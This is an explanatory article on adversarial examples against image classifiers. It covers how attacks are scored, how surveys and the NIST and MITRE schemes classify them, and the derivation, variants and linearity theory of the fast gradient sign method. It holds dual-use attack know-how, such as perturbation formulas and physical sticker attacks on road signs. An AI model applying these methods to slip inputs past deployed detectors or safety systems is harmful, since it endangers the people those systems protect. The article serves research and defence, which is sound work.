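# Classifying adversarial example methods: digital or physical, one-step or iterative, and how cost and success differ

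## What an adversarial example is and how an attack is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The standard illustration is a photograph in which every pixel has been changed slightly. The lecture *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) opens with one in which a person sees a pig and the model returns "airliner". The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea back to theoretical work of 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Modern interest dates from 2013, when two groups independently found that an attacker could use a neural network's gradients to produce such inputs.

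Researchers study adversarial examples partly for security, since an attacker might want to get a malicious file past a malware detector. They also use them to measure worst-case behaviour, which random testing rarely reveals. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a system that fails one time in a billion will almost certainly pass a million random trials. Someone searching for the failure may still find it.

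Researchers commonly classify methods for making adversarial examples by what the attacker changes and by how many gradient steps the method takes. In a digital attack, the attacker changes the data that enters the model. In a physical attack, the attacker changes something in the world, such as a road sign, that a sensor then records. A one-step attack computes one gradient and takes one step, while an iterative attack takes several steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

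### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values, usually scaled to between 0 and 1, and returns a probability for each class. It computes these probabilities using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network's last operation, called softmax, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model's label for the image is the class with the highest probability.

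The loss measures how badly the model did on one image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

A gradient is a list of slopes, each giving how fast the loss changes as one number changes. Training takes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the input, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

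Suppose a toy model classifies three-pixel images as cat or dog. It computes a score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and gives "cat" the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For a cat image with pixels (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), the score is 0.4, the probability of "cat" is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51.

- The gradient with respect to the weights is (−0.20, −0.16, −0.24). Raising any of the three weights a little would lower the loss, and a training step would do exactly that.
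- The gradient with respect to the pixels is (−0.80, 1.20, −0.40). Darkening the first and third pixels and brightening the second would raise the loss.

An attacker who moves each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss gets (0.4, 0.5, 0.5). The score drops to −0.2, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.45, and the label becomes "dog". The loss is 0.80, higher than the 0.75 estimated from the gradient. The gradient is exact only at the point where the attacker computed it, so it can help to take smaller steps and recompute it after each one.

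A forward pass runs an image through the network to get its probabilities and loss. A backward pass works back from the loss through the layers, using backpropagation, and gives the slopes for all the pixels at once. A gradient evaluation consists of one forward pass and one backward pass. It is a convenient unit of computation because it does not depend on hardware speed. *AttackBench* (2024) caps forward and backward passes for the same reason, after finding that new attacks had often beaten older ones in comparisons that allowed them different numbers of passes. Checking whether a finished image fools the model takes one more forward pass.

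### Two ways to state the attack problem

Write x for the image, y for its correct class, δ for the change, ‖δ‖ for the size of the change, L for the loss and f for the model's label. One version of the problem fixes how large the change may be and looks for the most damage:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat many earlier attacks as better or worse attempts to solve this one problem. The other version fixes the damage and looks for the smallest change that does it:

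minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

The budgeted version is easier to work with because an attacker can trim any change that exceeds ε. Its weakness is that a high loss doesn't guarantee an error. With many classes, the probability of the right class can fall to 0.4 and still be the highest. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, therefore sometimes call the output of an attack a "candidate", since the model may still classify it correctly. Every solution to the smallest-change version is an adversarial example by construction, but the change may be very visible.

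The two versions also produce different kinds of result, one an error rate at a stated budget and the other an average or median distance. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists this mismatch among the reasons published attacks are hard to compare. In principle, one can convert between them if the smallest harmful change is known for every image, but few papers report enough to do this. The share of images newly fooled at budget ε is the share whose smallest harmful change is no larger than ε.

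The work that gave adversarial examples their name used the smallest-change version. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, picked a wrong class l and looked for the nearest image that the network would assign to it. Solving that directly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum instead:

c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, l), with every pixel of x + δ kept between 0 and 1

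Here the loss is for the wrong class, so lowering it moves the image towards that class, while the first term keeps the change small. They minimised this objective with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients. They then searched for the value of the constant c that gave the closest adversarial example.

The attack worked on every image tried, across all the networks studied. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, an average change of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of them. The result therefore depends on the direction of the change and cannot be explained by a general fragility to noise.

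This method requires a lot of computation because each value of c needs a new optimisation, and each optimisation needs many gradient evaluations. Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested adding adversarial examples to the training data to make networks more resistant, which requires generating new examples as the network changes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered this impractical with such a slow optimiser in the inner loop. They proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient evaluation.

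### Norms, budgets and image sets

Two measures of the size of the change are common. The max-norm, written L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean norm, written L₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The max-norm and the Euclidean norm can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, three per pixel (red, green and blue). Shifting all of them by 0.031 gives a max-norm of 0.031 and a Euclidean norm of about 1.72. Switching one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms. The first change is therefore far smaller by the max-norm but clearly larger by the Euclidean norm. Neither norm closely matches human perception. Carlini and Wagner (2016) write in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance measure matches it perfectly, and they use the standard ones largely because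 earlier work did.

Papers usually state budgets in the max-norm, often as fractions of 255. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 1/255 is the smallest step a file can record. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets each value rise or fall by up to 8 levels. A value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11. Some papers leave out the division, so when Kurakin and colleagues write ε = 16, they mean 16/255.

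Papers on adversarial examples often use three image sets. MNIST consists of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The version of ImageNet that attack papers generally use contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 images set aside for validation.

A budget is hard to interpret without the name of the image set. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST, about eight times 8/255. They argued that people can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. The same budget would be obvious on a photograph.

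### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's parameters and can run backward passes through it. In a black-box attack the attacker does not, and at most can submit inputs and see the labels or probabilities that come back. NIST adds a gray-box category for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its weights. Without the weights there is no direct way to compute the gradient. A black-box attacker has to estimate it from many queries, or else build adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the real one. (The transfer rate measures how often examples that fool the first also fool the second.)

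Carlini and colleagues defend assuming white-box access, which may seem unrealistic, on the cryptographic principle that a system's safety should not depend on keeping its design secret. They add that resistance to white-box attacks implies resistance to black-box ones, but not the reverse.

Attacks also differ in whether they are targeted. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a particular wrong class chosen in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) notes that the two are equivalent when there are only two classes. The difference is large with a thousand classes, as in ImageNet, where an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls such mistakes uninteresting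 and introduces a targeted method to avoid them.

### Counting successes

The error rate under attack is the share of all attacked inputs that the model misclassifies, including those it would have misclassified without the attack. Many papers instead consider only the inputs that the model originally classified correctly, and report the share of these that the attack causes it to misclassify.

Suppose a model misclassifies 22 of 100 images before an attack and 65 after it. These figures approximate results from the large-scale ImageNet experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, in which a network called Inception v3 classified about 78% of clean images correctly and misclassified 65% of FGSM candidates at a budget of 16/255. The error rate under attack is 65%, but the attack did not cause all of these errors. If the 22 stay wrong, it changed the outcome for 43 of the 78 images the model had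 classified correctly, or 55%.

Even the 55% is a minimum, because altering a misclassified image sometimes makes the model classify it correctly. Each time this happens, one more of the 65 errors must come from the images that were originally classified correctly. The table shows the result if three of the 22 originally misclassified images become correct.

| | All 22 stay wrong | 3 of the 22 turn right |
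|---|---|---|
| Images turned from right to wrong | 43 | 46 |
| Error rate under attack | 65% | 65% |
| Success rate on the 78 initially correct images | 55% | 59% |
| Accuracy if the attacker alters only those 78 | 35% | 32% |

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared the true success rate with an approximation that misses these reversals, using 36 models and 19 attacks. On average, the approximation was too low by only about 3 percentage points.

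The error rate works well enough for comparing two attacks on the same model and images, since both start from the same 22 mistakes. It can mislead when the models differ. Suppose two models have clean accuracies of 95% and 60%, and an attack fools each on exactly half of the images it first got right. If their original mistakes stay wrong, their error rates under attack will be 52.5% and 70%, and the second model will look more vulnerable when it is only less accurate. *RobustBlack* (2024) uses the success rate on initially correct images for this reason.

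Papers define "attack success rate" differently. For untargeted attacks, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) counts errors over all inputs, while *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) counts only errors on inputs that the model originally classified correctly. The same experiment could therefore appear as 65% in one paper and 55% in another. On ImageNet, researchers often also report top-5 error, which counts a mistake only if the correct class is not among the model's five most probable classes. The 65% above is top-1 error, and the top-5 error for the same attack is 46%.

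Whichever count a paper uses, the result depends on both the model and the attack. Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget, but checking every change is not feasible for networks of realistic size. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains that experiments therefore give only an upper bound on that share, since a stronger attack may lower the measured figure and a weak one can make a fragile model look safe. Current practice is to run a fixed set of strong attacks, of which AutoAttack is the best known, and to count an image as safe only if all of them fail. A claim about accuracy under attack is testable only if it specifies the norm, the budget and the attacker's access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives defenders an example of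 such a claim: 90% accuracy when the attacker has full white-box access and can make max-norm changes of at most 0.031.

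## How published classifications divide the methods

Most published classifications use only one of the two distinctions. Surveys of algorithms tend to separate one-step methods from iterative ones, while work on how an attacker might reach a real system tends to separate digital attacks from physical ones. The definitions also differ enough that the same method can be placed in different categories.

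### One-step and iterative

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin et al., 2016) gives the most exact definition of one-step and iterative methods. A method is one-step if it produces a candidate "after computing only one gradient", and iterative if it applies many gradient updates. Anyone who can read the attack's code can apply this test. The classification doesn't depend on the model under attack or on whether the candidate fools it.

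They add that one-step methods often rely on a linear approximation of the loss, while iterative methods typically rely on no approximation. That is misleading for the best-known iterative attack, the basic iterative method. It repeats FGSM in small steps, so it makes a new linear approximation at every step and uses each one over a shorter distance.

Yuan and colleagues call the same distinction "attack frequency". Their one-time attacks optimise the example once, and their iterative attacks update it several times. These definitions don't mention gradients, so they cover more methods. The one-pixel attack, for example, uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for a single pixel to change and never computes a gradient. Yuan and colleagues class it as iterative, but it is neither one-step nor iterative under the 2016 definition.

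They also state that iterative attacks need more interaction with the victim's model, meaning more queries. This is true only if the attacker learns about the gradient by querying. An attacker with a copy of the model computes every gradient on the copy, so the victim's system receives only the finished image.

The number of steps in an attack is only loosely related to the number of queries it makes. ZOO (zeroth order optimisation), a black-box attack that Yuan and colleagues describe, estimates a slope by slightly raising and lowering one pixel value and comparing the model's outputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating its full gradient this way would take 6,144 queries. An attacker would need all of those queries for a single step along that gradient, but could take forty steps on a private copy of the model without querying the target.

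Another problem with the survey's summary table is that it sorts papers instead of methods. It lists two papers as one-time, sixteen as iterative, and none as both. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* is listed only as iterative, although it contains several one-step methods, one of which Yuan and colleagues describe in the survey's text.

*Adversarial Examples - A Complete Characterisation of the Phenomenon* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) uses the terms "single-shot" and "iterative" and presents the choice as a trade-off between speed and precision. Precision here means how closely an attack approximates the smallest change that causes an error. This description suits attacks that look for the smallest change, but it fits PGD poorly, because PGD (a close relative of the basic iterative method) uses its extra steps to raise the loss while keeping the change within a fixed size limit.

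Their catalogue of 22 attacks shows how lopsided the distinction is. It marks 18 attacks as iterative and three as both, which leaves FGSM as the only purely single-shot entry. Some of the labels also conflict with the text:

- The catalogue marks adversarial transformation networks as iterative. These are networks that someone trains to turn a clean image into an adversarial one, and Serban and colleagues themselves write that generating an example with them takes one step.
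- It also marks an attack called "strong adversary" as iterative, although they note that one version of it is identical to FGSM when the budget uses the max-norm.

Liang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense*, define a one-shot attack as an algorithm that needs one calculation to obtain "an adversarial example with a high attack success rate". This definition depends on success as well as the number of calculations. If FGSM fails against some model, it is not a one-shot attack, but it isn't an iterative attack either because it takes only one step. The same code could change category when used against a network trained to resist it.

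Liang and colleagues don't keep to this definition. Later in the survey they call FGSM a single-step attack and say that such attacks sometimes have a low success rate. They also define iterative attacks as slower than one-shot attacks, yet they write that DeepFool, an iterative method, finds more accurate changes than FGSM in less time. The definition would be better without speed and success, because if "one-shot" already means successful, nobody can ask how often one-shot attacks succeed.

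*3.3 Common Terms*, a page of the open textbook *Winning the Battle for Secure ML* (Maaroof, 2025), reuses the list by Liang and colleagues but drops the success condition. It defines a one-step attack as one that generates the example "in a single step using minimal computation". This is an improvement, but "minimal" is still vague, because one gradient evaluation on a large network can take more computation than dozens on a small one.

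### Digital and physical

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports on a contest that the research group Google Brain organised in 2017, in which teams submitted attacks on image classifiers and defences against them. The paper sorts attacks by the outcome the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, and how the attacker can feed data to the model. The third criterion separates digital attacks from physical ones.

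In a digital attack, the attacker chooses the exact numbers that enter the model. A spammer who alters an image file to get past a social network's spam detector comes close to this, although an image file limits which numbers are possible. In a physical attack, the attacker can only place objects in front of a camera or play sounds near a microphone. The numbers that reach the model then depend on the camera angle, the light, the distance to the microphone and other conditions the attacker only partly controls.

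The competition report does not include step count among its three dimensions. "Iterative attacks" appears only as a heading in its list of white-box digital methods, with a narrower meaning than in the surveys. Kurakin and colleagues use it for methods that reach a solution in a small number of steps, such as 40, and present these as a compromise between FGSM and the slower but more successful L-BFGS attack. L-BFGS is also an iterative optimiser, and the surveys by Yuan and Serban class it as iterative. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "iterative attack" alone whether a paper means ten gradient evaluations or thousands.

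*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) defines digital attacks as those that change the pixels after the camera has formed the image, and physical attacks as those that change objects before it does. For a car that photographs a stop sign, this definition gives the same answer as the competition report's. The two differ for data that never passed through a camera, such as a screenshot or a malware file. Altering that data is a digital attack by the competition report's definition, because the attacker controls it directly, but the camera-based definition doesn't apply because there is no camera image. The competition report's definition is based on access, so it also covers microphones and other sensors without rewording.

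*A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (Kotyan, 2023), a student's course project, classifies attacks in eleven ways. One of these, under the heading "format", separates digital attacks from physical ones. None separates attacks by step count, and Kotyan puts FGSM and PGD, the standard one-step and iterative attacks, in the same group of gradient-based attacks.

The surveys that classify methods as one-step or iterative don't also divide them into digital and physical, probably because there was little physical work at the time. Wei and colleagues counted the papers on physical attacks and defences in earlier computer vision surveys. Six of the seven surveys from 2018 to 2021 covered between zero and eight such papers, while Wei and colleagues covered about a hundred.

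Maaroof lists five pairs of terms, including digital or physical and one-step or iterative, but does not combine these two. Maaroof's example of a physical attack is obstructing a camera's view. This is an odd choice because someone can block a camera without an algorithm, so the attack is neither one-step nor iterative.

### Combining the two distinctions

Circumstances usually determine whether an attack is digital or physical, because that depends on what the attacker can alter. An attacker who wants passing cars to misread a sign but has no access to the cars' computers has to alter the sign. The attacker can normally choose how many steps the algorithm takes, and could run one or a hundred on a copy of the model before printing anything.

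It is questionable to list step count as part of the threat model (the description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do), as Yuan and colleagues do. They argue that an attacker who needs an example in real time may have to settle for a one-time attack. That can happen, but the limit then comes from the deadline, and a faster computer would fit more steps into the same time. A defender who assumes that attackers will take only one step has no way to enforce that limit.

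Since the two distinctions are independent, they give four combinations, and each has at least one known example.

| | One-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital** | FGSM | Basic iterative method, PGD |
| **Physical** | FGSM images, printed and photographed | ShapeShifter |

The digital examples are the standard ones. For the physical one-step case, Yuan and colleagues describe experiments in which FGSM images still worked after being photographed with a phone camera. Wei and colleagues describe ShapeShifter, which targets traffic sign detectors, as an iterative attack that also optimises over transformations of the image so that the result works under varied viewing conditions.

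The four groups differ greatly in size. Most attacks in the literature were white-box and digital when Kurakin and colleagues wrote the competition report, and nearly all the attacks in Serban's catalogue are iterative. Unlike ShapeShifter, FGSM was not designed for the physical world. It appears in the physical one-step group only because experimenters printed its output and photographed the prints. They could do the same with the output of any digital method, including the basic iterative method.

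### The NIST and MITRE schemes

Two reference schemes from American institutions do not classify attacks by step count. One, in the March 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It places adversarial examples under "evasion", which means changing the inputs of a model already in use so that its predictions change. The report mentions iteration only when describing individual methods, such as FGSM and its iterative extension.

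Domain is not one of NIST's dimensions either. One of the six attacker capabilities that Vassilev and colleagues list is control over test data, but they do not separate control over a file from control over an object in front of a camera. Their section on white-box evasion includes a paragraph on physical attacks, covering printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs. Physical attacks do not require white-box access, though this placement could suggest that they do. Wei and colleagues list many black-box physical attacks, including one that casts shadows on traffic signs and queries the model to find effective shadows.

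MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry *Craft Adversarial Data* sorts the methods into four kinds by the attacker's knowledge of the target model and access to it. *White-Box Optimization* and *Black-Box Optimization* follow the usual division by access, and MITRE says black-box optimisation is generally less effective and needs more queries. *Black-Box Transfer* covers attacks through substitute models. In *Manual Modification*, the attacker changes the input by hand, perhaps by trial and error.

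An attacker with the model's weights who runs FGSM and one who runs PGD for a hundred steps are therefore both doing white-box optimisation.

MITRE's ATLAS includes the physical domain as a separate kind of access. *Physical Environment Access* covers attackers who can reach the place where a system collects its data and can then carry out modified versions of attacks designed for digital access. *Physical Countermeasures* covers the objects they might make or buy, such as stickers and T-shirts with adversarial patterns, or laser pointers that interfere with a sensor. An analyst would describe an attack on a road sign by combining entries: white-box optimisation for the pattern, physical countermeasures for the sticker, and physical environment access for putting it on the sign. This separates the algorithm from the attacker's situation more cleanly than NIST's scheme does.

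Neither institution explains why it leaves out step count, but cases in the NIST report suggest a reason. Many real attackers compute no gradients, so a scheme built around gradient steps would not cover their attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, with no optimisation. In another case, a man used wigs to get past ID.me's face recognition identity checks as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

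### What each distinction is useful for

Step count is mainly useful to people who run attacks or read the results. It gives a first idea of how much computation an attack needs, which matters most when generating examples in bulk. Serban and colleagues note that adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples, uses fast methods. Step count also helps readers judge claims of robustness, because a model can resist one-step attacks and still fail against iterative ones. It doesn't indicate who could carry out the attack on a deployed system.

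Knowing an attack's domain, digital or physical, helps the owner of a system decide which attacks to plan for. A website that accepts image uploads has to consider digital attacks. The maker of a driver-assistance camera has more reason to worry about physical ones, unless an intruder can get into the car's software. Domain also determines what an attack has to withstand. According to Wei and colleagues, a physical adversarial example has to survive the camera's lens and image processing, keep working as distance, angle and light change, and avoid attracting attention.

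Serban and colleagues point out that a physical attacker who can alter a stop sign could more easily cover it or take it down. An adversarial sticker is worth using only if it has some advantage over these cruder methods, such as going unnoticed for longer.

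## Attacks that take one gradient step

Most one-step attacks are variations on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full budget, up or down, in whichever direction should raise the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)

In this formula, g is the gradient of the loss L(x, y) with respect to the pixels, and "sign" replaces each entry of g with +1, −1 or 0.

### Deriving the formula

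Goodfellow and colleagues started from the budgeted version of the attack problem and replaced the loss with its linear approximation around the clean image:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker controls only the changes δ₁ to δₙ. Under a max-norm budget, each change can lie anywhere between −ε and ε regardless of the other pixels, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε if gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative. Together these choices give the perturbation ε · sign(g), which raises the estimated loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the slopes gᵢ.

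The size of a pixel's slope doesn't affect how far the attack moves it. A pixel with a slope of 0.001 moves as far as one with a slope of 10, because moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

Under a Euclidean budget, by contrast, the pixels share one limit. Changing one pixel leaves less for the others, so the attacker should change the pixels with steep slopes more. For a change of fixed length, the sum g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ is largest when δ points in the same direction as g. The best change is therefore the gradient rescaled to length ε, or ε · g/‖g‖₂, and the estimated rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₂.

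In the three-pixel cat-and-dog model, the gradient for the cat image was (−0.80, 1.20, −0.40). FGSM with a max-norm budget of 0.1 changes the pixels by (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which has a Euclidean length of 0.17 and gives an estimated rise of 0.24. A step of the same length along the gradient, (−0.09, 0.14, −0.05), gives a slightly larger estimated rise of 0.26, but it exceeds the budget because the second pixel moves by 0.14.

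*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) gives the estimated rise in loss under any norm as ε times the gradient's "dual norm", which is the sum of absolute slopes for a max-norm budget and the ordinary length for a Euclidean one. If the budget instead limited the sum of absolute changes, the best attack would change only the pixel with the steepest slope.

The derivation leaves out the limits on pixel values. A white pixel can't become brighter, so attackers usually clip the result to the valid range, and the loss may then rise less than the formula predicts.

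### Linear models

Suppose a model computes a score as a weighted sum of n pixels, and the mean absolute weight is m. Moving each pixel by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image with n = 3,072, m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is

0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

No pixel changes by more than about 0.031, and each contributes only 0.0003 on average to the total change in the score. In a two-class model like the cat-and-dog one, the total change would lower the score from 0.9 to −0.06 and the probability of the correct class from 71% to 48%.

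If every weight has size 0.01 but the attacker picks each pixel's direction by coin toss, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is then about 0.017, one fifty-fifth of the shift from following the gradient's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise explain that random noise is weak because its weighted sum is zero on average.

For a two-class linear model, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget. The loss curves, as it did in the toy model, but it always rises as the score of the correct class falls, and the weights determine which direction lowers that score fastest. The gradient therefore has the same signs everywhere. One full step moves every pixel to its limit, and further steps would push it the same way, so they would not change the image.

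With more than two classes, one gradient step may not find the best perturbation, even if all the scores are linear. Goodfellow and colleagues note that it is usually impossible to find one perturbation that aligns with the weights of every class. The gradient combines the weights of several classes in proportions that depend on the current probabilities, so its signs can change as the image changes. An attacker could still avoid iteration by computing the best perturbation for each wrong class and keeping the most effective one.

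### Variants

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues compared several one-step methods, which differ mainly in the label used to compute the loss and in how they scale the gradient.

| Method | Formula | Direction of the step |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)) | Away from the correct class |
| FGSM with the predicted label | x + ε · sign(∇L(x, ŷ)) | Away from the class the model currently picks |
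| One-step least-likely-class method | x − ε · sign(∇L(x, y_LL)) | Towards the class with the lowest probability |
| One-step random-class method | x − ε · sign(∇L(x, y_rand)) | Towards a class chosen at random |
| Euclidean version | x + ε · ∇L(x, y)/‖∇L(x, y)‖₂ | Away from the correct class, favouring steep slopes |

The predicted-label version is useful when the attacker doesn't know the correct label. It is identical to FGSM if the model classifies the clean image correctly, but if the model is wrong, stepping away from its answer may correct the mistake. Kurakin and colleagues recommend this version for testing because it avoids label leaking, in which a network trained on FGSM images learns to infer the correct label from the perturbation.

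Targeted methods subtract the gradient, since lowering the loss for a class raises its probability. Choosing the least likely class as the target adds no computation, because the forward pass already produces all the probabilities. The model may not predict the target class after the attack, but the error rates for these methods usually count any wrong answer as a success.

In one experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise instead of photographs, took one step along the gradient of a chosen class's probability, and checked whether a CIFAR-10 network then classified the result as that class. This worked in 75.3% of attempts on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They expected lower success with more classes, because the step might raise the probability of some other class instead.

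The Euclidean version needs a much larger ε to make a comparable change. On a CIFAR-10 image, an FGSM step is about 55 times as long as a Euclidean step with the same ε. Some other variants maximise the model's uncertainty. Others, such as R+FGSM, take a small random step before computing the gradient.

### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues presented FGSM as a consequence of a theory about why adversarial examples exist. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. On one such view, adversarial examples were rare points scattered densely among the normal images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. They argued instead that networks are too linear:

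1. Images have thousands of pixel values, and a max-norm budget limits each one separately. In a linear model, the combined effect of many tiny changes can therefore grow with the number of pixels while the max-norm stays the same.
2. Neural networks behave almost linearly, because near-linear functions are easier to train. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which either output zero or pass their input on unchanged. Engineers also tune networks with curved sigmoid units to stay mostly in the units' near-linear range.
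3. A cheap perturbation that is optimal for a linear model should therefore also fool a neural network.

FGSM tests the third step directly. The table gives the main results from 2014, all for models that were not trained to resist attacks. "Confidence" is the average probability the model gave to its wrong answers.

| Model | Image set | Budget | Error rate under FGSM | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
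| Softmax classifier with no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not equivalent to 0.1 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. A logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% without an attack and 99% under FGSM. Averaging twelve maxout networks barely helped, since an attack on the whole group still produced an error rate of 91.1%.

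The RBF (radial basis function) network, by contrast, is strongly non-linear because its units respond only to inputs near a stored point. FGSM still fooled it on more than half the images, but the network's confidence was almost zero, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as support for the theory, although they couldn't train deeper RBF networks to fit the data well.

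"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" plots a maxout network's ten class scores for one MNIST image as ε varies along the FGSM direction. The scores follow nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persist over a wide range of ε. This fits the explanation that adversarial examples result from the model's linear behavior much better than the idea that they are scattered points.

A later theorem supports the argument for two-layer networks with random weights. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one gradient step changes the sign of the output with high probability. For an input with d values, the step only needs to be about 1/√d as long as the input, so the relative change shrinks as d grows. The proof shows that the network is almost linear over distances much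 longer than the step. Their experiments with up to six hidden layers gave the same result once the networks were large enough. But all these networks had random weights, and Bubeck and colleagues point out that some trained networks resist one-step attacks.

### Objections to the argument

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the premise that more pixels make a linear classifier easier to fool. A small change to every pixel shifts a linear score by an amount that grows with the number of pixels, but the score itself can grow at the same rate. They trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and again after enlarging the images to 200 by 200, about 50 times as many pixels. Both classifiers had 2.7% error. Fooling them on 99% of test images took Euclidean changes of 4.6 and 31 respectively,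 a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

This shows that a high pixel count alone is not enough, but enlarged digits are a favourable case for the objection. Interpolated pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, so the image stays as well aligned with the weights as before. If the added weights had independent random signs, the score would typically grow only with the square root of the number of pixels, and the effect of an aligned perturbation would overtake it. The random networks in the 2021 theorem have weights of this kind. Trained networks probably fall between these two cases.

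Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier used only the right half. Moving an image to the class boundary turned its right half grey, which people would also see as halfway between the classes. Linearity is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, and whether a linear model has them depends on its weights and the data.

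They propose instead that the boundary between classes can tilt until it passes very close to the data. This can happen along directions in which the training images hardly vary, because tilting there barely reduces accuracy. A small step in such a direction crosses the boundary, even if the boundary is flat.

The premise that networks are nearly linear has also been tested directly. A ReLU network is made up of many linear pieces, and in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a way to find every piece along a straight line. The line from a clean image to its FGSM counterpart crossed many pieces. For a normally trained MNIST network, the median density of pieces along this line was 1.36 times that in a random direction.

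Many pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients along the line, and found an average difference of more than 250%. According to a bound from Bubeck and colleagues, the relative error of a linear prediction is at most the largest relative change in the gradient within the length of the step. A change of 10% would therefore guarantee a prediction accurate to within 10%, but a change of 250% gives no useful guarantee.

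The result is strong evidence that these networks are not nearly linear in general. It is weaker evidence that FGSM should fail, because the 250% figure combines changes in the gradient's size and direction, while FGSM uses only the signs of its components. FGSM can work on a curved loss if enough of those signs remain useful along the step, so its success in 2014 could not establish that the networks were nearly linear.

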